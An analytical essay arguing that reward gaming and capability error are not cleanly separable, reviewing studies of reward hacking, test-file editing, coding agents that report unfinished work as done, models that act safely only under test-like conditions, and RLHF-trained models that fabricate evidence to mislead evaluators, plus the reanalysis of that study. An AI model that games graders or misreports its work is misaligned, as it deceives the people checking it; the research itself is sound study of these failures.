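# Why reward gaming and capability error are not cleanly separable categories

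## What do "reward gaming" and "capability error" mean, and why separate them?

Reward gaming and capability error are two explanations for why a trained AI system produces a bad result that looks like a good one. Reward gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behaviour that scores well without achieving what the score was meant to measure. A capability error is a failure that happens because the system lacks the knowledge, information or skill to do the task. People mostly attribute a bad result to one or the other, not both.

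A well-known early case fits both descriptions. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on the judgements of people who watched short videos of them. One robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. According to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the work, the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This misled the graders, which fits reward gaming, but the hand also had not learned to grasp, which fits capability error. Nobody supposes that it meant to deceive anyone. The systems involved were very simple compared with current ones, which is part of what makes the example useful. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, places the hand among early cases in which simple algorithms hit on high-scoring behaviour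 "more or less by accident" and training then reinforced it.

### How a score shapes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. A grader, whether in training or testing, can be a person, a learned reward model, a set of tests or another AI. Its score is a proxy reward because it stands in for something the designers want but cannot measure directly. Rogero gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of a program), which stands in for working code.

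The hand's training shows where a gap between proxy and purpose can open. People are far too slow to score every moment of a process that runs for hundreds or thousands of hours. So Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper behind the post, asked people only to compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and to pick the better one. A typical comparison took a contractor three to five seconds. A separate network, the reward model (DeepMind (2017) called it a "reward predictor" in its own announcement), then learned to predict those choices. Write R₁ and R₂ for the total reward that the model assigns to each clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

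P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, and ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the robot towards whatever the model scores highly. The formula has no term for whether the hand is holding anything, so the task enters only through people's choices. To allow for human error, the method assumes a 10% chance that a person answers at random, and such errors tend to cancel out over several hundred comparisons. But a hand in front of the lens can mislead anyone watching through that camera, and this error always favours the robot, so it doesn't cancel out.

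Other training replaces human judgement with automatic checks. A program compares the system's answer with a known answer, or runs its code against tests, and sets the reward based on the result. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way to watch video of a robot and estimate how far along the task is, with higher rewards for estimates closer to the true figure. Checks like this leave less room for a trick of perspective, but they are still proxies. The researchers could compute progress from the positions of objects for simulated robots, but not for real video, where they used a frame's place in an expert's recording as the measure of progress.

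The same paper reports a failure like the hand's, but with a large model as the grader instead of a person. The researchers trained robots from scratch with an AI model as the only grader. When that model was GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, the robots failed mainly by learning behaviour that raised the grader's estimate of progress without completing the task. They reached a 50% success rate on 7 of 40 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 24 with the purpose-built grader.

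### Why people want the two apart

The most practical reason to separate them is that they seem to call for different repairs. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and attributes it to the specification, not the learning algorithm. On that view, an algorithm that finds a loophole is working well, and the designers should fix the loophole. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the repair into revising the score and tightening the environment, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. OpenAI's fix for the hand, drawing thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, is arguably some of each. A capability error seems to call instead for more training, better data, a larger model, or just the document the system was missing.

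In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction for the same purpose. They distinguish misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, where it does not realise what its outputs will lead to. They separate the two because the countermeasures differ. Their strategy against misalignment begins with better oversight, while their remedies for mistakes include making the system more capable. They also say that the areas are not mutually exclusive, and a footnote extends "knowingly" to cover an "instinctive" bias that a model has picked up, so misalignment includes many habits that people would not ordinarily call knowing.

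The distinction also matters for blame. When a programmer hands in broken code with a note saying that it works, the manager wants to know whether the programmer knew it was broken. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay about daily work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes coding agents that oversell their results, skip parts of a job and then report it finished. The essay would call a human colleague who did this "pathologically dishonest", though it acknowledges that the analogy has limits.

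The distinction also matters for judging trust and danger, because each label implies a prediction about how a failure will behave. A habit that training kept because it got past a grader will turn up where checking is weakest, so checks will understate how often it happens, whereas an error that no grader favoured has no special tendency to escape notice. Capability errors should also diminish as systems improve, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Calling a failure a capability error therefore implies that it will mostly go away as systems improve. That prediction is hard to make about the failures in the Redwood Research essay, which says it is unclear how far many of them are problems of alignment and how far they are problems of capability.

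### Two questions, four cases

"Reward gaming" and "capability error" answer different questions, and much of the difficulty comes from treating them as rival answers to one. The selection question is whether a flawed reward selected the behaviour. The ability question is whether the system, as it stood, could have done the task. Someone who says "reward gaming" is usually answering yes to the selection question, though *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people also use the term for a system that cheats on a task set in its prompt, whatever its training rewarded. Someone who says "capability error" is answering no to the ability question. Both answers can be right about the same behaviour. The examples below are invented, but each is of a familiar kind.

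| | The system could have done the task | The system could not have done the task |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed reward selected the behaviour | An assistant able to write a general date parser returns stored answers for the dates in the visible tests, because such shortcuts passed in training. | An assistant cannot find an intermittent bug. It suppresses the error message, the tests pass and it reports a fix, because such patches scored well in training. |
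| No flawed reward selected the behaviour | An assistant that normally writes correct loops stops this one an item short. | An assistant calls a library function that changed after its training data ended, and the program crashes. |

Almost everyone would call the stored dates gaming and the outdated library call a capability error. The short loop is a slip, and neither label fits it very well. The suppressed error message is the difficult case because both labels apply to it.

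The robot hand belongs in that cell. It might have learned to grasp under better feedback, but the ability question concerns the system as training had left it, and that system had not learned to grasp. The Redwood Research essay describes something similar in current work, where the parts of a job that agents skipped were typically the harder ones or those they were more likely to get wrong. The essay's tentative explanation is that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded skipping such parts without saying so.

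*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, adds results from a wider range of models. Weak and strong models alike came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the weaker models scored much lower on held-out tests, which a system cannot see while it works. They had fitted their code to the visible tests without building the underlying structure that real use would need. The gap between the two scores narrowed as models became more capable but never reached zero. This is good evidence that a high proxy score and a lack of skill occur together. It is weaker evidence about selection, because test scores do not show what each model's training had rewarded.

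Evidence on selection has to come from elsewhere, ideally from comparing the same model before and after a given kind of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, cites one such comparison. On a tool-use benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a variant tuned by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive, which seems right because the comparison covers only one family of models.

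Ability is also hard to establish for a particular failure. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text games, such as a file containing the solution, and recorded how often models used them and how often models won without them. Twelve models took shortcuts in 17% of runs and won 52% of the games they played without one. The models can therefore often win honestly, but these results don't show whether a model could have won the particular game in which it took a shortcut. In a separate experiment on three of the games, most models took shortcuts more often as the game got harder, so the games in which they took shortcuts are probably not typical.

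Even a clear way of sorting failures can leave one of the questions unanswered. Schroeder and colleagues divide their robots' failures into reward hacking, where perceived success is high and true success is low, and "signal-limited" failure, where both are low. This division is clear and useful for repairing a grader, but the robot fails at the task in both cases, and only the grader's score differs.

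### Whether the system represents what it is doing

The word "gaming" also tends to bring in the representation question, which is whether anything inside the system represents the output as a failure that will pass for a success. "Bluff" is used here as a neutral word for an output that looks like a success but isn't one, whether or not anything in the system represents it as such. The hand's movement was a bluff in this sense. An honest attempt tries to do the task and presents the result for what it is.

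The question remains open for current language models. Roth and colleagues ask whether the shortcuts they saw reflect "deliberate intent or merely limited understanding", and compare the models to a child who has heard the rules of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and still puts a large disk on a small one. They lean towards intent, because in some recorded reasoning models acknowledge the rules before breaking them, and because a model that has taken a shortcut once nearly always takes it again. The recorded reasoning is the better evidence. Repetition rules out chance, but a learned heuristic (a rule of behaviour fixed by training and applied without any reasoning about reward) would produce the same repetition. Roth and colleagues concede that one cannot always tell. The agents in the Redwood Research essay are no easier to interpret. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions,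 they typically said at once that they had not, so the information was available somewhere, though perhaps not in a form that guided their earlier report.

If training reinforced a habit because it got past a grader, and the habit appears when the system cannot produce an honest solution, the failure is a product of the flawed reward and also shows the limit of the system's skill. Both are true regardless of intent, and the facts do not settle whether the failure was "really" reward gaming or a capability error. This argument covers only failures of this kind, and it does not change how the stored dates and the outdated library call are classified.

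The strongest opposing view holds that some cases are clearly reward gaming, others are clearly capability errors, and tests can sort most of the rest. Evaluators can hold back some checks, read the system's working, or close the loophole and see whether an honest solution appears. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI sorted 3,810 runs that had passed a benchmark into legitimate passes, unearned passes and unearned violations. A violation requires evidence of a concrete mechanism, of a knowing choice (unless the act is deceptive in itself) and of relevance to the grade. Maintainers can then use the labels to decide what to repair. If an agent copied the reference solution, they should cut off access to it. If an agent wrote sound tests but put them in the wrong file and passed anyway, they should fix the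 task description or the grader.

Two of the authors independently labelled 39 runs and chose the same one of three labels for 31 of them. That is respectable agreement for a judgement that involves intent, and the rival view only requires that most cases can be sorted. But the scheme identifies only exploitation that left evidence. The plain "unearned" label covers the rest, which can include both an agent that lacked the ability to do the task and one whose training had rewarded the same kind of bluff.

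## How can one learned habit come from both a fooled grader and a lack of skill?

Ordinary training can produce a habit of bluffing without any person or program deciding to deceive. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for training language models on checkable tasks. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a grader scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the average and negative if it scored below. An update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and the loop repeats.

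Suppose a system produces ten answers to a hard programming problem, of which five are honest attempts and five are bluffs. Two of the honest attempts work, and the grader passes them. It rejects the other three, which are broken, and passes three of the bluffs. Since half the answers passed, each passing answer gets an advantage of +1 and each rejected answer gets −1. The advantages add up to −1 for the honest attempts and +1 for the bluffs, so the update moves the system towards bluffing.

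The update uses only the scores, not the reasons for them, so a pass for a convincing fake reinforces bluffing as strongly as a pass for working code reinforces honest attempts. The three broken programs also make the model less likely to try writing working code. If two of them had worked, honest attempts would have passed more often than bluffs, and the update would have favored honest attempts. The same would have happened if the grader had caught two more of the bluffs.

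### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

A small model makes this exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it allows the system only two strategies. An honest attempt is correct with probability p, which stands for skill. A bluff is always wrong. The grader passes all correct work, but it also has two false acceptance rates: it passes plain wrong answers with probability e and bluffs with probability q. An honest attempt therefore passes with probability p + (1 − p)e, and bluffing pays when

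q > p + (1 − p)e, or equivalently p < (q − e)/(1 − e).

With e = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Bluffs that pass (q) | Skill (p) | Honest attempts that pass | Strategy that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 | Bluffing |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.82 | Honest attempts |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.37 | Honest attempts |

When q is 0.6, bluffing pays for any system whose skill is below about 0.56. When q is 0.3, the threshold falls to about 0.22 and even the weaker system does better by trying. Either change removes the habit, whether the system gets better at the task or the grader gets better at catching bluffs. (That makes it awkward to split the blame between them, which is a separate problem.)

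If the grader passed bluffs no more often than other wrong answers, q would equal e and the threshold would be zero. A system with any skill would then do better by trying. So a grader can make many mistakes without training a system to bluff, as long as the mistakes don't favour bluffs. Rad and colleagues reach a similar result for random errors. In their model, training drives out wrong answers if the grader passes right answers more often than wrong ones, and the errors only slow this down. The grader in the first row of the table meets that condition, since it passes all correct work and 60% of bluffs, yet the weaker system learns to bluff. The outcomes differ because Rad and colleagues sort answers into kinds that are each right or wrong, and training shifts weight among them, whereas a system with p = 0.3 can't simply choose to give a right answer and fails most of the time when it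 tries.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic grading errors by training two small language models to add and subtract decimals. With an accurate grader, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but barely changed the final accuracy. In other runs, the grader also passed any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly correct working and levelled off at a lower accuracy. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed almost to zero. The models had started writing imitation Python sessions with made-up outputs, such as −33.054 for a sum that comes to 79.637. This bluff replaced arithmetic that the models could have learned. Because the trigger words were artificial, the experiment shows what systematic errors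 can do to training, but not how often real graders make errors this exploitable.

### How the habit takes hold

The model so far gives the direction of learning but not its speed. Write b for the probability that the system bluffs and h for the pass rate of honest attempts, p + (1 − p)e. Let a single adjustable number z set the balance between the two strategies, with b = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Averaged over many samples, a basic policy-gradient update with learning rate η changes z at the rate ηb(1 − b)(q − h). A change in z in turn moves b by a factor of b(1 − b), so

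db/dt = ηb²(1 − b)²(q − h).

Rad and colleagues derive an equation of this form for right and wrong answers, and the algebra is the same for any two options. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the speed of learning but not its direction.

The sign of q − h determines which strategy wins, and b determines how fast. If bluffs make up 1% of outputs, the habit grows more than 600 times slower than it would at 50%. If the system never bluffs, training can't strengthen the habit, however gullible the grader, because the loop can only reinforce what the system has produced.

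IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, in which models discovered some exploits by chance. The researchers built four training tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct, with only occasional audits, and they learned to report success either way. In another, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, and the models learned to behave safely only in the style that resembled a test. In both tasks, models stumbled on the exploit, received a reward for it and then used it more and more. In the third task, summaries were scored by word overlap, and in the fourth, a model could edit the score field of an automatic evaluation. The summary exploit earned a reward from the start, so models didn't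 have to find it by chance. The article is good evidence that chance discovery can be enough to start such a habit, but it gives little indication of how often this happens because it reports no rates.

A model can also learn to bluff from its training data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle, to combine given numbers into a target number, and a program that checked the solution. A model could solve the puzzle or edit the files so that the check passed. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the puzzle, even though cheating would also have earned reward. That fits the b² in the equation, since a bluff that a model almost never tries hardly becomes more common.

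The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the check, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its final evaluation, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct solution. Those cheats stayed in the training data because the check missed them, and training turned what o4-mini did when it lacked skill into Qwen's main strategy.

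### How a training artefact becomes a limit of skill

The equation above treats skill as fixed, but skill also changes during training, and honest work improves only when the system tries it. A simple way to write this is

dp/dt = λ(1 − b)p(1 − p),

where λ sets how fast practice pays off. The factor 1 − b is the share of outputs that are honest attempts. The factor p is there because training needs some successes to reinforce, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. This is again an illustration, but Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, found the same dependence in a simple reinforcement-learning problem that they could solve exactly. A system that learns from its own outputs gets little useful data while it is bad at a task, so it improves slowly. When two tasks shared parameters, progress on one could stall or reverse progress on the other, and the neglected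 task then sat on a long plateau. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers gave the system the right answers to copy. So a skill can fail to develop because of how the system gets its practice, even when the same system could learn it by another route.

We can apply both equations to two copies of a system that starts with p = 0.3. One copy trains under a strict grader, with q = 0.3. Trying earns slightly more reward than bluffing, so this copy keeps practising and reaches, say, p = 0.8. If someone then loosens the grader to q = 0.6, bluffing still earns less reward than trying.

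The other copy trains under the loose grader from the start. Bluffing earns more reward than trying, so b rises and the copy practices less. By the time 99% of its outputs are bluffs, its skill grows at a hundredth of the pace of a system that always tries. Its skill must pass 0.56 for it to stop bluffing, but bluffing has removed most of the practice that would get it there. If evaluators now block the bluffs and ask for honest work, this copy will usually fail. They will correctly record that it lacks the skill, but it lacks the skill because the loose grader rewarded bluffing more than trying.

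Throughout training, p and q remain separate quantities, and a researcher could estimate p at any moment by forcing honest attempts and q by feeding bluffs to the grader. This is strong support for the view that the categories separate cleanly, because the questions about selection and ability can both still be answered. But these measurements can't show how p reached its current value. A p of 0.3 after training looks the same whether the task is beyond this kind of system or the system stopped practising it.

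In the idealised equations, the second copy eventually escapes because its share of honest attempts shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Escape can take a very long time, however. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the general problem self-trapping. Each option's preference changes at a rate proportional to how often the system picks it, so a better but rarely picked option gains ground very slowly. In their example with three options, a system that started with a 1% chance of picking the best one took more than 7,000 updates to escape a worse one, even though every update used exact averages.

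Real training uses samples, which makes the problem worse. With b at 0.999 and groups of eight answers, about one group in 125 contains an honest attempt, and roughly one in 400 contains a correct one. Training runs have limited budgets, so a long enough delay is in practice a permanent limit.

### Lock-in in the gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gives the most direct evidence of such lock-in. The researchers adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based tests from 2017, into text that language models could play. Some of the grids have an observed reward, which training maximises, and a separate hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. The prompt showed the model the grid, its own symbol and the available moves, but not the objective. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion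 parameters, in four environments. Before training, all four models scored near the minimum in each environment, and the later gap between observed and hidden reward was absent.

In Boat Race, the agent is meant to drive laps of a small track, and it earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead stepped on and off a single arrow. For the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, observed reward levelled off at about +22 and hidden reward at about 0. Driving laps would have raised the hidden reward to around +50. Both models started with hidden rewards below −20, so training helped before it stalled.

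One comparison suggests that the loop earned no more observed reward than proper laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that Çağatan and Zhao tested without gridworld training, drove proper laps and collected an observed reward of about 24. If the smaller models could have earned as much from laps, then q and h were nearly equal, and an exploitable reward can't fully explain the habit. The smaller models found the loop immediately and GRPO reinforced it, but they never completed a lap for GRPO to compare with it.

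Absent Supervisor is closer to the two-strategy model because its exploit actually yields more reward. A short path crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. At 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about +40 and the hidden reward about +25. At 7 billion, two of three runs ended near +25 and +10, and the third stalled.

Çağatan and Zhao describe these as failures of exploration and attribute them to the models' initial competence. A language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it settles on that before trying anything else. They say the safe path in Absent Supervisor is not hard to follow. If so, the failure is a poor example of missing skill, which is a serious objection to treating lock-in as a capability error.

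I̶t is less clear that the models had the skill in the relevant sense.

Before training, the models could read a grid and make legal moves, but their scores were near the floor, and the fact that a model has never completed a lap is little evidence that it could. Training the same models on the hidden reward would help settle whether they had the skill. The results of the attempted repairs are consistent with lock-in whether the cause was a fooled grader or a lack of skill. Finer credit for individual steps, a longer memory of past moves and a mild bonus for varied output left the result unchanged, and a strong bonus made the output incoherent. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut.

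The study is limited by its 14-billion-parameter runs in Boat Race and Absent Supervisor, which stopped before fully converging for lack of computing power. The prompts also withheld the objective, so some of the looping may reflect ignorance of the task. When another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, was told to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from about −9 to 22, a big improvement but still less than half of what the Thinking model achieved without being told.

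Lock-in can happen without a flawed proxy. In Island Navigation, the observed and hidden rewards are identical, and the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. The smaller models mistook water tiles for the goal, probably because entering either one ends the episode. The agent loses a point for each step, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering until time ran out. GRPO therefore reinforced walking into the water, and the misreading became a habit without anything fooling the grader. The 7-billion-parameter model also learned to walk into the water, but one run of the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal and scored close to the maximum.

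Khalifa and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison of what a model learns with and without examples of cheating. When they removed those examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rarely cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles, so the task was well within what that model could learn. The models trained with the cheating examples solved fewer puzzles as cheating spread, but this alone doesn't prove that they had lost the skill. Measured success is roughly (1 − b)p, where b is how often a model cheats and p is how often it succeeds when it tries. A model that cheats 96% of the time therefore can't solve more than 4% of the puzzles, however skilled it is.

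Egashira and colleagues tested how easily accurate grading can rescue a run by swapping in a perfect grader at regular intervals. One accurate step in ten was mostly enough for runs that would otherwise have levelled off. Runs heading for collapse still collapsed at that rate, though a little more slowly, and needed accurate grading at every second step.

### What the model leaves out

The two-strategy model assumes that honest work and bluffing take equal effort, but honest work usually takes more. If training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for an honest attempt because of its extra length, the weaker system's reward for honest work under the strict grader falls from 0.37 to 0.27. That is less than the 0.3 it gets for bluffing, so the habit comes back. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied a similar case, in which training adds a reward for brevity to the reward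 for correctness. They prove that if the easy reward is certain and the hard one is not, the averaged GRPO update converges on the easy option from any starting point. In their experiments, a small model trained only on correctness used 205 tokens (word fragments) to correctly find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. With the brevity reward added, it gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens. Wanting brevity is reasonable, so this failure came from how the rewards were combined. The pull towards the easy option weakens as success on the hard task becomes more certain.

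Learning to bluff also takes training. *Is It Thinking or Cheating? (2025)* reports training a model on mathematics problems with the answer leaked in the prompt, either directly or behind one to three steps of reasoning. The model exploited the direct leak within a few training steps and took longer with each added reasoning step, but it reached nearly full reward in every version. In the two-strategy model, making the bluff harder to find would make b start to rise later without changing which strategy wins.

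The model also treats skill and the quality of bluffs as unrelated. A rising p alone would make exploits less frequent, but IBM Research reports that they became more frequent as models grew more capable, often alongside real improvement. One plausible reason is that better models write better bluffs. If q rises to 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.89, and the system with p = 0.8 now learns to bluff.

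Real outputs often mix the two strategies. In Khalifa and colleagues' study, one of the models that learned to cheat without seeding changed the puzzle's target to match an expression it could compute, so its output was part arithmetic and part bluff. A system can also try on easy tasks and bluff on hard ones, in which case a single bluffing rate would describe it badly. Roth and colleagues found more shortcuts on harder games, which fits this pattern, but they measured finished models, so their result doesn't show how the pattern arose.

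Finally, the model covers only one task, whereas training on one task changes behaviour on others. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. Models that exploited the loopholes more often at the start did not always reach a 50% exploit rate sooner, and repeated runs with the same settings differed. A better order of the same problems let training run 96.6% longer before exploits took over. Putting easy problems before hard ones made matters worse, which is surprising if early practice builds the skill that makes bluffing unnecessary.

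Models also carry these habits beyond the training tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were exploits rose from 3% before this training to 38% afterwards. The method also changed, from overriding the check to writing in the expected answers. IBM Research likewise reports that exploits carried over to new tasks and to student models trained on a cheating model's outputs. A habit that a system learned because it lacked skill can therefore appear on a task it could have done honestly, where it is reward gaming without any capability error.

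## Did models trained on human feedback learn to mislead, or could they not find the answer?

Most of the experiments so far used programs as graders. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human graders, and reported that ordinary training made language models better at convincing them but no better at the task. In December 2025, three other researchers published a re-examination of the code, in which they found that for most of the reading questions the model had never seen the part of the story it needed.

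### The original experiment

Wen and colleagues applied RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the method that produced the robot hand, to two tasks. The first was QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. For each question, they kept the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They used models that were small even for the time, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming.

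Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could measure correctness separately from approval. They trained with three proxy rewards. For the reading questions, one reward model imitated human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY answers, and a more general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and pick the better one. For programming, a pilot study had shown that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests and trusted the result. The proxy reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This reward imitated people fairly well, since its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between the evaluators' verdicts and correctness.

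Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading answer and could consult the passage. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Few people could read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so those judging reading answers had to rely partly on the model's argument.

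| Proxy reward in training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The paper's headline increases of 24.1% and 18.3% are the percentage-point rises in the false acceptance rate in the first and last rows. Wen and colleagues calculated that rate only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of problems can't explain the rise. After training, evaluators in the first row did worse than chance.

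Carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' higher error rates either. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes both times, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three set-ups, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

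### What the evaluators approved

One reading question was about redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals. Before RLHF, the model chose the wrong option and defended it with a muddled argument that publishers would save money by no longer charging readers. After RLHF, it chose the same wrong option but defended it with long quotations that included named economists and figures in billions of dollars. Wen and colleagues class this as fabricated evidence. The evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the "statement and statistics". In other cases, the trained model picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, or kept arguing for one option where the earlier model had drifted into defending the other.

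The programs show the same pattern. In one problem, the earlier model wrote a short program with a separate checking function, whose tidy layout helped the evaluator find the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops with no helper functions. The evaluator couldn't follow the logic and wrote tests instead, all of which the program passed. However, it passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, while the earlier model's more readable program passed 58.3%. The trained model also avoided errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

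These outputs are all bluffs, but it is harder to say whether anything in the models represented them as failures. Wen and colleagues' one piece of evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Other researchers had used such a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in its prompt. It separated flawed from sound programs with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. On the RLHF models, a refined version of the method did little better than chance.

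This fits the idea that the models had no hidden knowledge contradicting their outputs. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that such probes work only where a model's output conflicts with an internal representation of the truth. But a failed probe is weak evidence that the representation is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites newer studies in which probes scored well below chance after reinforcement learning or under prompted deception, and points out that a probe that ranks answers backwards still tracks something related to truth. A score near 50%, like the one here, could mean that the model had no representation of the truth or that it had one somewhere the probe didn't measure.

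### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this work by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes how they first re-ran the reading experiment with the original code and the general reward model, and reproduced the result up to the stage that involves people. The proxy reward rose during training and accuracy fell somewhat. They then noticed that their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

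The cause seemed to be that the code cut each story off after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable, but far less than this. To measure the effect, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full story, the shortened story, the question and both options, and asked whether the shortened story still settled the answer. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o was probably a reasonable judge, since it chose the right option from the full story more than 90% of the time. The standard was strict, though, and a shortened story that fails it can still contain hints that let a model do better than guessing.

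The grader had even less information. During training, both reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but never the story, so they could reward an answer only for how closely its argument resembled ones people had liked, not for being correct. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but a reader could easily take the list as shorthand, because it also omits the story from the inputs of the trained model, which did see part of it.

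The criticism is milder for programming. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions (Chandna and colleagues give 35% in one place and roughly 30% in another) and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit may explain some of the unreadable code without the model having learned to mislead, because losing reward for overlong programs would favor dense code. It doesn't explain why the wrong programs passed the evaluators' own tests. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect in programming.

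### What changed when the stories came back

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the model and the grader the full story, which required switching to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that can take in 128,000 tokens. They also changed the prompts to have the model reason before answering; the original prompts had asked for the answer first. Accuracy rose to about 70% and the gaming disappeared.

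The size of the improvement is uncertain because a note in the post says accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with training, while the appendix says it rose from 36% to 70%. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the 36% figure may count unfinished responses as wrong. The post mentions that such responses were common early in training, but doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the model learned to answer the questions, which the original model had not.

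Three things had changed at once, so they ran another version. They kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and no longer showed them to the grader.

| Stories | Model and prompts | Accuracy after training | Proxy reward up, accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut for the model, withheld from the grader | Llama 2, original prompts | About 50% | Yes |
| Cut for the model, withheld from the grader | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Near chance | No |
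| Full for both | Llama 3.1, new prompts | About 70% | No |
| Full for both | Llama 2, original prompts | Not run | Unknown |

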